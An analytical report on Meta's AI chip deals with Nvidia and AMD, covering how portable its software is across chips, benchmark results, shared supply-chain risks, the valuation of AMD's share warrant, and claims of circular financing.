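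The partnership extends to other equipment and possibly to software. *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Meta would buy more Spectrum-X equipment and BlueField-4 chips, which handle networking, storage and security tasks. Meta will also consider using OpenShell, Nvidia's toolkit for running AI agents in isolated environments. Meta already has its own way to isolate Muse, which works inside virtual machines. If Meta switched to OpenShell, Nvidia would supply part of the agent's software as well as the chips it runs on.

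Meta is buying Nvidia hardware to run Muse, its most important new product and its closest to "personal superintelligence". The February deals therefore did not reserve training for Nvidia and inference for AMD, whatever AMD's share turns out to be. Nvidia also made the same sort of promise as AMD, offering "maximum performance per watt" for agents.

The October agreement is much weaker evidence against the claim that Meta is spreading its purchases across suppliers. Meta had too little computing capacity to launch Muse worldwide, so it had reason to order more from every company that could deliver. AMD's racks were arriving the same week. Google's TPUs were already in use, and talks about leasing more of them became public five weeks later.

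Nvidia could sell Meta many more chips and still lose share. Meta's committed gigawatt from AMD, the gigawatt of MTIA and the 375 megawatts of TPUs come to about 2.4 gigawatts. By a rough calculation, if Nvidia now supplies 85 per cent of Meta's AI chips, it would have to add more than 13 gigawatts over the same period to keep that share. If it supplies 75 per cent, it would have to add only about 7 gigawatts, and its February agreement alone could exceed that if "millions" means three million Rubin GPUs.

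Nvidia's share of Meta's chips will therefore probably fall, but not by much unless Meta takes more than the first gigawatt from AMD. Any fall is likely to come first in recommendation, where Meta can use MTIA or AMD's GPUs instead, and later in training Muse.

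## Can Meta move its work from one supplier's chips to another's?

AMD's GPUs can replace Nvidia's only for work that runs well on both. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta and AMD, reported that models compatible with AMD GPUs make up more than 60 per cent of Meta's production models, weighted by the resources they use. The figure comes from a discussion of inference, so it may leave out training.

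Meta could therefore already move a good deal of its work to another supplier's chips. The benefit depends on how fast the work runs on the new chips and how much engineering the move takes.

### From model code to the chip

Meta's engineers write most of their models in PyTorch, a software framework that began at Meta. A PyTorch program describes a model as a series of operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers, and the description is the same for every chip. PyTorch's full library has more than 540 of these operations, according to *Triton for MTIA* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

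To carry out an operation, a chip runs a kernel, a small program that divides the calculation among the chip's processing units and brings them the data. Programmers can write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs in CUDA and for AMD's in HIP, a similar language within ROCm. They can also use Triton, which has compilers for chips from several manufacturers. PyTorch's compiler, Inductor, generates Triton kernels automatically. Nvidia and AMD each supply libraries of ready-made kernels for the most common operations.

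| Layer | On Nvidia | On AMD | Work needed to move a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch | Usually little or none |
| Portable kernels | Triton | Triton | Recompile, then retune |
| Vendor-specific kernels | CUDA | HIP | Translate automatically, then retune or rewrite the slow ones |
| Matrix multiplication library | cuBLAS | hipBLAS | Switch libraries and check the speed |
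| Library for exchanging data between GPUs | NCCL | RCCL | Switch libraries and check the speed |

Meta is gradually relying less on CUDA. Meta's 2025 paper *KernelEvolve* reports that the company has more than 8,000 Triton kernels, which is more than it has in CUDA.

### Why translated code can be slow

AMD's tools translate CUDA code into HIP, and Zhang and colleagues found that most translated programs run with little manual effort. Many run slowly, though, because programmers wrote them for Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia's GPUs run a program's parallel threads in groups of 32, while AMD's use groups of 64. Code designed for groups of 32 can leave part of each AMD group idle.

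Another problem comes from AMD's use of chiplets. One of Meta's kernels checks millions of entries, and each thread that finds invalid ones adds its count to a single shared counter. AMD's MI350X has eight compute chiplets with separate caches, which have to coordinate every addition. Raising the share of invalid entries from zero to a fifth made the kernel take 8.5 times as long on the MI350X and 3.3 times as long on Nvidia's B200.

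The engineers rewrote the kernel so that each block of 1,024 threads adds up its own errors first and then updates the shared counter once. This cut the number of updates from about a million to about a thousand. The new kernel ran more than four times as fast on the MI350X, which overtook the B200. Jensen Huang had complained that moving data between pieces of silicon takes time. He was right in this case, but Meta could fix the problem in software.

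### Ten recommendation models on AMD and Nvidia

Zhang and colleagues trained ten of Meta's production recommendation models on both AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's B200, using the same number of GPUs for each comparison. AMD's speed ranged from 82 to 130 per cent of Nvidia's, with a geometric mean of 101.2 per cent. AMD was slower on six of the ten models. The model with the 82 per cent result used a number format that the B200 supports directly, while the MI350X has to emulate it with three multiplications.

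Reaching that average took a lot of tuning. After porting one feed-ranking model directly to AMD, the engineers made its training 1.5 times as fast. A model that only matched Nvidia after such an improvement would have started at two thirds of Nvidia's speed. Part of the gain came from the MI350X's larger memory, 288 GB of HBM compared with 180 GB on Nvidia's B200, which let the engineers process more examples at once and store results they would otherwise have had to recalculate.

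The comparison also favours AMD because the MI350X can use more power. Meta allows it 1,000 watts but limits the B200 to 750 so that it can cool the B200s with air. Nvidia's usual version of the B200 runs at 1,000 watts. If both GPUs ran at Meta's limits, the MI350X would do about 24 per cent less work per watt at the average speed in the comparison.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge Nvidia's advantage but say that power is a small part of total cost, and that Meta chose the MI350X because its total cost is lower. This may explain what Zuckerberg meant by "efficient". Meta seems to have cared more about work per dollar than work per watt, at least for this generation of GPUs. That choice becomes a disadvantage if Meta runs short of electricity.

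### Why a finished model is easier to move

A company can move inference gradually. It can send 1 per cent of requests to servers with AMD GPUs, compare the answers and the speed, and then send more, or switch back if something goes wrong. Inference also needs fewer kernels than training, and engineers can tune them for one model at a time.

In *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel*, Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested how far a single kernel could serve both makes of GPU. Their kernel computes attention, the step in which a language model uses its stored keys and values to weigh earlier tokens. They wrote it entirely in Triton as a replacement for FlashAttention, a leading attention library with more than 70,000 lines of code, mostly in CUDA.

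On Nvidia's H100, the first version of the kernel reached only 19.7 per cent of the performance of FlashAttention 3. Redesign and tuning raised that to between 98.6 and 105.9 per cent. Similar work made the kernel 5.9 times as fast on AMD's MI300. The finished kernel still uses different settings for Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so some of the tuning is specific to each vendor. The tests used a small model answering one request at a time, which is much easier than running a busy service.

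Training is harder to move because many GPUs work in step and regularly wait for one another. It also needs "backward" kernels, which calculate how to adjust the parameters and have been a weak point for AMD. *HipKittens* (October 2025), a paper on programming AMD GPUs, measured PyTorch's built-in backward kernel for attention at 259 trillion operations a second on the MI355X, about a tenth of the GPU's peak speed. AMD may have improved the kernel since.

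Meta and AMD also had to speed up data exchange between GPUs. AMD's communication library was at first about half as fast as Nvidia's, but the engineers narrowed the gap to 10 to 15 per cent.

Hardware failures make large training runs harder still. If each GPU failed once every ten years on average, a job on 128 GPUs would lose one about every 28 days, and a job on 20,000 would lose one about every 4.4 hours. Zhang and colleagues report that the rate of training failures on the MI350X has more than halved from its peak and is "steadily converging" on the rate for Meta's Nvidia GPUs. Even a modest remaining difference could matter for a very large run. Almost all of Meta's recommendation jobs use 128 GPUs or fewer, so AMD's good results on them are weak evidence that Meta could train its next Muse model on AMD hardware.

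Meta has trained language models on clusters of more than 2,000 MI350X GPUs, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how fast the training ran. In a test that PyTorch published, AMD and Meta engineers trained the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on up to 1,024 of AMD's MI325X GPUs. Going from 128 GPUs to 1,024 gave 96 per cent of the ideal increase in speed. Kernel tuning had made training 2.77 times as fast, but the results do not include a comparison with Nvidia.

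*Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes training a language model on 12 trillion tokens with the older MI300X. The engineers had to write their own kernels for several basic steps. AMD's GPUs can train language models, but Meta has not shown that it could switch a leading model to them without a long delay.

### Where inference is hard to move

Meta's advertising models use more than 200 operations just to prepare data. If a chip lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate CPU servers, which takes extra time. The KernelEvolve paper reports that, for one model on MTIA, using separate servers raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds. Meta requires advertising response times below 100 milliseconds.

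Large language models pose a different difficulty because several GPUs have to exchange results for each token. These exchanges can take up to 30 per cent of the response time, according to Meta (2026). On the day of the February deal, Meta released RCCLX, a new communication library for AMD GPUs that lets programs use the same commands on AMD and Nvidia. One of its new methods cut the time per token by about 10 per cent on the MI300X. At release, the library lacked some features of Meta's Nvidia version. Meta had tuned another new method only for single servers, so that method would need more work for the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack.

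Moving to MTIA is a bigger step, because the chip works on blocks of data with specialised units instead of running thousands of threads. Even so, Zhu and colleagues tried 16 Triton kernels written for GPUs, and 11 ran well enough on MTIA without rewriting. Two needed small changes to how they addressed memory, and one needed a change to its number formats. The other two were so complex that the engineers had to optimise them differently for MTIA.

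The engineers also found kernels that depended on some GPUs filling unused memory slots with zeros. MTIA left the slots as they were, so the kernels produced wrong numbers there. Such errors can be worse than a crash, because a model may keep producing plausible answers.

### AI agents that write kernels

Until recently, the expert work needed to switch chips was a strong reason to stay with one supplier. The KernelEvolve paper estimates that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise one kernel for one platform. At that rate, 200 data-preparation operations would take one person 8 to 31 years per platform, while a new generation of hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months.

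KernelEvolve is a system of AI agents that write a kernel, test it, and use the results to improve it. It produced correct kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations on each of Nvidia, AMD and MTIA chips. It cuts the time needed to write a kernel from weeks to hours.

The speed of the AI-written kernels varies more. For one operation that Meta uses to analyse users' histories, the kernel was 62 per cent faster than the better of two PyTorch versions on Nvidia's H100, but only 6 per cent faster on AMD's MI350. On MTIA it was 4.7 times as fast. The H100 kernel ran at less than half PyTorch's speed on much larger inputs that it wasn't designed for, so Meta keeps the standard versions as a fallback.

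Zhang and colleagues used similar agents on dozens of production kernels for AMD chips, with a success rate above 80 per cent. One attention kernel started at half the B200's speed and ended up 15 to 20 per cent faster than the B200. According to the podcast Semi Doped's introduction to an interview with a Meta vice-president, AI-written kernels had "flipped the economics" of using several kinds of chip.

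Meta's agents now do some of the software work that Valle expected to take AMD a long time, which makes Meta's threat to buy less from Nvidia more believable. But the agents can also write kernels for MTIA, which makes it easier for Meta to leave AMD.

### What Su's 95 per cent measures

On AMD's February call, Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research asked how much of Meta's software work for the custom MI450 would transfer. Lisa Su replied that "95-plus percent is the way you should think about it". She meant that AMD's other customers could reuse almost all of it, because the custom chip shares the MI450 architecture. The estimate is plausible. Meta would also benefit from improvements that other customers make.

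Su's claim doesn't cover moving from Nvidia to AMD. A kernel written for AMD could work on every MI450 and still not help with Meta's existing CUDA code. Su also didn't say whether she was counting lines of code, hours of work or something else. A small amount of code can matter a great deal, as Meta's error-counting kernel shows.

Some of Meta's tuning may not carry over even from its older AMD GPUs to the custom one. The engineers gained speed on the MI350X by using its large memory. If SemiAnalysis is right that the custom MI450 has 144 GB of memory, it has half as much as the MI350X and less than the B200. Meta would then have to undo some of that tuning or spread its models over more GPUs.

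### Does the custom chip make Meta dependent on AMD?

Only AMD can supply the custom MI450, which it designed for Meta alone. If the chip is late or disappointing, Meta can't buy it elsewhere. AMD also depends on Meta, because it would have trouble finding another buyer for chips that Meta didn't want. Meta has committed to only one gigawatt, and it could probably switch to the standard MI455X without much new software.

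Meta's models could make it more dependent on AMD than the chip itself does. In one test on the MI350X, the engineers enlarged a feed-ranking model from 8 attention layers to 20 and improved its predictions by 0.11 per cent. Zhang and colleagues say gains of this size usually take months. The larger model fits in the MI350X's memory, but on B200s it would need more GPUs. If Meta adopted it, moving back to the B200 would mean paying for those extra GPUs or accepting worse predictions. This dependence may not last long, since Nvidia's Rubin has as much memory as the MI350X.

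Data centres are a longer commitment than software, and Meta's hardware is becoming harder to swap even as its software becomes easier to move. Meta runs AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's B200 on the same air-cooled platform, which makes it easier to choose between them. AMD's Helios and Nvidia's Vera Rubin, by contrast, are complete liquid-cooled racks with different designs. Helios follows an open standard, but ABI Research considers the design "very specific to AMD (and Meta)" and suitable for only a few data centres.

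### Suppliers that AMD and Nvidia share

AMD and Nvidia both rely on TSMC, which ABI Research calls the only manufacturer that can make the most advanced chips at scale. TSMC also made the first two generations of Meta's own chip, MTIA. AMD's newest compute chiplets use a different process from Nvidia's, so a fault in one process would not necessarily stop both companies, but an earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of the island could.

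High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's B200 use the same generation, HBM3e, and Meta's own MTIA 300 needs HBM too. TSMC also does much of the work of joining memory and processors in one package for both AMD and Nvidia. ABI Research describes TSMC, the memory makers and the packaging companies as racing to add capacity. AMD's Lisa Su said in February that "the supply chain, overall, is tight".

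In a memory shortage, buying more from AMD could make matters worse, because a standard MI455X uses 1.5 times as much HBM as a Rubin GPU. The smaller custom MI450, as SemiAnalysis described it, would use only half as much as a Rubin.

Broadcom is another shared supplier. According to ABI Research, Helios relies on Broadcom's circuits for high-speed links between GPUs, and Broadcom also helps Meta develop MTIA. A problem at Broadcom could delay two of Meta's alternatives to Nvidia.

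| What goes wrong | Does having both AMD and Nvidia help Meta? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia or AMD raises its prices | Yes, for new orders and for work that runs well on both |
| Nvidia's or AMD's next rack is late | Partly, if the other company has racks available and Meta has a suitable building |
| One company's GPUs have a serious defect | Partly, if Meta has spare capacity on the other's |
| HBM or advanced packaging runs short | Very little, since both companies need them |
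| TSMC stops production | No |
| Meta runs out of electricity | No, unless the other company's GPUs do more work per watt |

Even when the software is ready, Meta is unlikely to have idle AMD GPUs to use if something goes wrong with its Nvidia ones, because it is short of computing power. It would have to slow down less urgent work, such as experiments, to make room. A second supplier is therefore more useful to Meta when it is negotiating its next order than in a sudden emergency.

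## Did Meta choose AMD's chips or AMD's shares?

AMD's offer of shares gave Meta a reason to buy its GPUs that was unrelated to their performance. If the shares were valuable enough, Meta could sensibly have chosen a worse chip to get them. How much the shares explain Meta's choice depends on what they are worth and what Meta has to do to earn them.

### The terms of the warrant

The warrant lets Meta buy up to 160 million AMD shares at $0.01 each. All of them would cost $1.6 million, so they are effectively free. In its annual report, AMD (2026) reported 1,630 million shares at the end of January. Meta's 160 million would equal 9.8 per cent of that, which the press rounded to 10. But AMD would issue new shares to Meta, raising the total, so Meta would own 8.9 per cent of the company if it bought them all.

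According to AMD's Form 8-K, the shares vest, or become due to Meta, in tranches. The first tranche vests when AMD has shipped the first gigawatt of GPUs, and Meta can get all 160 million shares only by buying six gigawatts. Vesting also depends on AMD's share price, with thresholds that rise to $600 for the last tranche. Meta must also meet "certain other technical and commercial conditions" before it can exercise a tranche. The 8-K does not describe those conditions, and AMD redacted parts of the attached contract as confidential.

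Meta can exercise the warrant until 23 February 2031. It needs AMD's consent to transfer the warrant to any company it doesn't control. Once it has the shares, it can sell them, subject to securities law and some limits in the contract.

AMD's share price had climbed above $600 by early October 2026, according to Insider Monkey's *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*, but that alone did not earn Meta any shares. Later that month Meta was still testing its first Helios racks, far short of a gigawatt. The 8-K also does not specify whether a threshold still counts as met if the price falls back before Meta has bought enough GPUs.

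### What 160 million shares are worth

AMD's shares closed at $196.60 the day before the announcement, according to Fintool. On 24 November, *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026) valued Meta's 160 million shares at about $72.6 billion, or $454 each.

The table compares the shares with press estimates of $60 billion and $100 billion for all six gigawatts. Longport's *AMD secures a $100 billion order from Meta* attributed these estimates to Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal*. The lower estimate is $10 billion a gigawatt, which only just meets Jean Hu's guidance of double-digit billions per gigawatt, so the higher estimate fits her guidance better.

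| AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Share of a $60 billion contract | Share of a $100 billion contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| $196.60 (23 February 2026) | $31.5 billion | 52% | 31% |
| About $454 (24 November 2026) | $72.6 billion | 121% | 73% |
| $600 (threshold for the last tranche) | $96 billion | 160% | 96% |

The first two rows show what all the shares would be worth at those prices, but Meta can't collect all of them unless AMD's stock reaches $600. At that price, the shares would be worth nearly as much as the higher estimate of Meta's total payment for the GPUs.

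The value of the shares also changes quickly. AMD's shares fell 10.9 per cent on 30 October and another 7.5 per cent on the next trading day, to $466.84, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). Over those two days, the value of 160 million shares fell by about $16 billion, roughly the price of a gigawatt of AMD's GPUs.

### A rebate from AMD's shareholders

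The arrangement resembles a volume rebate, in which Meta pays cash for the GPUs and receives AMD shares once it has bought enough of them. If Meta had valued the shares at February's price and expected to earn them all, they would have been worth 31 per cent of a $100 billion contract. AMD claims a smaller saving from the hardware, saying its standard Helios rack costs up to 23 per cent less per token than Nvidia's. The shares could therefore have mattered more to Meta than the hardware. A cautious buyer would have valued them at much less, though, because AMD's share price had to triple before the last tranche could vest.

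AMD's existing shareholders bear the cost. An investor who owned 1 per cent of AMD would own 0.91 per cent after Meta received all its shares. Filings Digest (2026), an anonymous newsletter, points out that AMD also delays the cost, because the shares vest only as Meta reaches later milestones. A lower price for the GPUs would have cost AMD money from the first delivery.

AMD's accounts have started to show the cost of its warrants to Meta and OpenAI, with a non-cash charge of $1,097 million for the third quarter of 2026 (Colliander, 2026, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*). AMD revalues the warrants every quarter, mainly according to its share price, so the charge grows when its shares rise. Hu expects these revaluations to increase, and AMD plans to say more during 2027 about when it will issue the shares.

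A rebate normally has a fixed size, but the value of Meta's share award depends on how investors value all of AMD, including its CPUs and the GPUs it sells to other companies. Meta could also buy all six gigawatts and still miss the last tranche of shares because AMD's share price never reached $600.

A rebate would also have cost AMD cash, and it did not have tens of billions to give away. AMD (2026) reported $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Shares let AMD offer Meta far more than it could have paid up front. They are less convenient for Meta than a rebate, because it has to pay for the GPUs long before it can sell any shares.

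AMD's shareholders may be better off after paying for this "rebate". If the price rose from $196.60 to $600, the shares they already owned would gain about $658 billion, compared with $96 billion for Meta. The warrant would cost them the most when their own shares had risen the most. But much of such a rise would have nothing to do with Meta, and without the warrant they would have kept all of that part.

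### The objections on the February call

Analysts questioned the share award within minutes. On AMD's call of 24 February, Vivek Arya of Bank of America said that AMD was giving away about $30 billion in shares for $30 billion to $35 billion in net income, which looked like "an even swap". He asked why AMD needed to give up 10 per cent of its equity if the product was so good, and whether every MI450 customer would now want the same.

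Su replied that each deal of this scale was unique, and that she did not think every MI450 customer was "of this size and scale". She said this one was "very accretive" to AMD's earnings, meaning it would raise earnings per share. She also asked investors to look beyond the immediate economics, saying that Meta's orders would help AMD's software mature and shape its later products, and that Meta would benefit from the shares only if AMD's other shareholders did too.

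Arya's calculation understates what AMD would give up if everything went well. He counted the profit from all six gigawatts but valued the shares at February's price. Meta gets all the shares only if AMD's share price reaches $600. At that price, they would be worth about three times the profit he expected.

AMD's shares nevertheless rose to $214.89 before the market opened that day, adding about $30 billion to the company's value. Investors knew about the warrant by then, so on balance they thought the deal was worth more to AMD than the warrant would cost it. This was only a first reaction, but it counts against the idea that the deal was an even swap.

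Su's point about earnings is weaker than it sounds, because Hu had specified "non-GAAP" earnings per share, an adjusted measure that AMD defines itself. The deal looks better on this measure partly because it leaves out the warrant charge, which came to 66 cents a share in AMD's reconciliation of its earnings, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). In the third quarter, AMD earned $2.09 a share on its adjusted measure and $1.46 under standard accounting rules.

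Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS said Meta's terms sounded to him like "the exact same deal that OpenAI got", down to the share prices. He asked whether Meta had seen OpenAI's contract and agreed to buy if it got the same terms. Su answered "It's not like that", then described Meta's history as a customer and how few companies build on this scale.

### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's

The terms support Arcuri's suspicion. AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI was also for up to 6 gigawatts and included a warrant for 160 million shares at a cent each. The Decoder headlined its article *AMD basically copy-pasted its OpenAI deal for Meta*. Two companies with different finances and workloads would be unlikely to arrive at the same numbers independently, so OpenAI's contract was probably the starting point. Meta had no reason to accept less than a competitor had received.

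That explains the form of the agreement, but Meta already wanted AMD's GPUs. It had installed hundreds of megawatts of them before it had a warrant. If Ma and colleagues are right, Meta's recommendation teams had also chosen the custom chip before the company formed TBD Lab in mid-2025. In that case, the engineers could not have picked the chip to get a warrant, because AMD had not yet made even its share deal with OpenAI.

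The shares better explain the size of the deal. Meta went from hundreds of megawatts to a commitment of one gigawatt and an option on five more, and the warrant rewards it for taking them. Su came close to saying this. *Meta could end up owning 10% of AMD in new chip deal*, a news report from the day of the announcement, quotes her as saying the structure would help AMD keep "a clear seat at the table" when Meta decided what it needed next. On the call she had said that the MI450 would have done well without the agreement, but not that Meta would have signed up for six gigawatts.

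In November, Bob O'Donnell of Technalysis Research, quoted by Colliander, similarly thought that the incentives had played a part in some of AMD's sales but that pent-up demand for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more.

AMD's next large agreement offers a partial test. In July 2026 AMD announced that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, would install up to 2 gigawatts of MI450-series GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027. AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and the announcement mentions no warrant.

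| | OpenAI | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Maximum order | 6 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts |
| What AMD offers | Warrant for 160 million AMD shares | Warrant for 160 million AMD shares | Investment of up to $5 billion |
| What AMD gets besides GPU sales | $0.01 a share | $0.01 a share | A stake in Anthropic |

Su was right that AMD would not have to offer every MI450 customer the same deal. Anthropic's is much cheaper for AMD. AMD's full investment comes to $2.5 billion per gigawatt, and it gets Anthropic shares in return. If Meta's warrant shares were spread evenly over six gigawatts, Meta would pay almost nothing for 26.7 million AMD shares per gigawatt. Those shares would be worth $5.2 billion at February's price and $12.1 billion at November's.

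But AMD also put up money alongside Anthropic's order, so the deal doesn't show that the GPUs sell on their merits alone. The deal is also a third the size of Meta's, so it doesn't show whether AMD could have won a six-gigawatt customer without giving away shares. AMD was also in a stronger position by July, when Helios was in full production, than in February, when it was asking Meta to order a rack that no customer had yet used at scale.

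Other chip companies have begun to use shares in the same way. Colliander reports that Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and that Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares. Cerebras and Marvell are both much smaller than Nvidia, and a smaller supplier can use shares to persuade a large customer to take the risk of relying on it.

### AMD and Nvidia buy Meta's shares

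In October 2026 AMD and Nvidia agreed to invest in Meta. Meta announced on 26 October that it would sell new shares to pay for AI infrastructure, its first public offering of new stock since 2013, according to 孙. It planned to raise $35 billion immediately and up to $60 billion more from early 2027. A day later it increased the first part to $37.5 billion, bringing the total to up to $97.5 billion.

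AMD pledged $1 billion and Nvidia $3 billion. Meta had said the two companies and Broadcom together planned to buy $5 billion, so Deutscher inferred that Broadcom would probably invest the remaining $1 billion.

*Meta, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a financial newsletter's reading of the companies' filings, reports that the suppliers in these purchases agreed to pay the same price on the same terms as everyone else. Under the February warrant, by contrast, AMD had offered its own shares for a cent. The newsletter concludes that a supplier made a concession "only once" in the two transactions.

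Meta could easily have raised the money elsewhere. Dina relayed a Bloomberg report that investors asked for about five times as many ordinary shares as Meta was selling. Meta was offering $25 billion of them, which implies demand of roughly $125 billion.

### The charge of circular financing

The October purchases revived the complaint of circular financing that Rick Heitzmann had made about the AMD deal in February. Suppose a chip maker invests $1 billion in a customer, which then spends it on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $1 billion in revenue, but no money has come in from outside. If many sales work like this, demand looks stronger than it is, and the chip maker could lose both its investment and its customer when outside funding runs out.

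TechSpot's *Meta gets $3 billion from Nvidia* (2026) applied this criticism to Nvidia's investment, which came alongside Meta's plans to buy more Nvidia hardware. 财新网's *英伟达向Meta投资30亿元 AI循环交易延伸至美股七巨头* (2026) wrote that circular AI deals had spread to the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, and that the strain on Meta's funding was already visible. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia's web of AI bets* described the stake in Meta as the latest in a long series of investments, loans and guarantees that worried some on Wall Street.

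The usual reply is that Meta has large revenues of its own, mostly from advertising. The table combines figures from TechSpot, 孙 and Cape Fear Advisors.

| Meta's finances in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $64.6 billion |
| Cash from operations, first nine months | $96.9 billion |
| Capital spending, first nine months | $83.0 billion |
| Free cash flow, third quarter | −$2.1 billion |
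| Forecast capital spending, full year | $135 billion to $145 billion |
| Planned share purchases by Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom | Up to $5 billion |

Over the nine months, Meta's business brought in more cash than the company spent on buildings and equipment. The suppliers' $5 billion would cover about 6 per cent of that spending. AMD's $1 billion is also about 6 per cent of the price of the first gigawatt, so even if Meta spent all of it on AMD's GPUs, nearly all the money for them would come from elsewhere. The charge of circularity is therefore weak here, though it would be much stronger against a young company that could not afford the chips without its supplier's help.

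Meta's finances are getting tighter, though. To reach its forecast for the year, it would have to spend roughly $50 billion to $60 billion in the last quarter, while its operations brought in an average of $32 billion a quarter up to September. It has also taken on $24.9 billion of new debt and stopped buying back shares, on which it spent $26.2 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

Meta's larger obligations are still to come. Cape Fear Advisors counts $824.9 billion in other commitments and leases that have yet to start, which is more than three years of revenue at the current rate. Some of the leases run for up to 30 years, so Meta does not need all the money soon, but $121.4 billion of its non-cancellable contracts fall due in 2027. The newsletter still thinks Meta is paying for its expansion as a creditworthy company can, with its own cash, debt and shares.

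The February warrant is circular in a different way. A large order from Meta raises AMD's share price, which makes the warrant more valuable and gives Meta more reason to order. The rise on the morning of the announcement added $2.9 billion to the value of Meta's 160 million shares. But if AMD's share price fell far enough, Meta would lose much of its incentive to take the optional five gigawatts, just when AMD most needed the orders. ABI Research distinguished the warrant from Nvidia's "circular" deals because Nvidia takes stakes in its customers, while AMD was offering a customer a stake in itself. Since October, AMD has also taken a stake in Meta.

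### Meta's independence as a buyer

The suppliers' holdings in Meta are too small to give them much influence over what it buys. Even if investors valued Meta at only $1 trillion, about four times its yearly revenue, $5 billion would buy just 0.5 per cent of the company. Zuckerberg also controls a majority of the votes through a separate class of shares. The three investors compete for Meta's orders, so they would be unlikely to agree on what to ask for.

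The investments could matter more if Meta came to need them. In October, investors wanted far more shares than Meta was selling, but Meta plans to raise up to $60 billion in 2027. If investors lost interest by then, a supplier with cash to invest could reasonably expect orders in return. Nvidia could invest more easily than AMD, which has much less money to spare.

AMD's warrant is a greater threat to Meta's independence, because it lowers the effective price of AMD's chips every time Meta later chooses between AMD and Nvidia. Suppose Meta wants to buy another gigawatt of capacity, AMD charges $17 billion, and the order would earn Meta 26.7 million AMD shares. At November's price, those shares are worth $12.1 billion. Even if Meta counted only half that value, to allow for the risk of never receiving the shares, it would effectively pay AMD about $11 billion. Nvidia would have to offer a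 much lower price or a much better rack to win the order.

The shares help Meta bargain with Nvidia, which has to compete with AMD's price minus the value of the shares. But they could also lead Meta to use AMD's GPUs where Nvidia's would do the job better. This incentive is strongest when Meta is close to earning a tranche of shares.

Owning AMD shares would affect Meta's choice of supplier much less than earning them. Suppose Meta held 8.9 per cent of AMD and gave a $17 billion order to Nvidia instead of AMD. At the profit margin Arya's figures imply for a $100 billion contract, AMD might lose about $5.6 billion in profit. Meta's part of that loss would be $0.5 billion, or 3 per cent of the order, and Meta could avoid it by selling its AMD shares as soon as the contract allowed.
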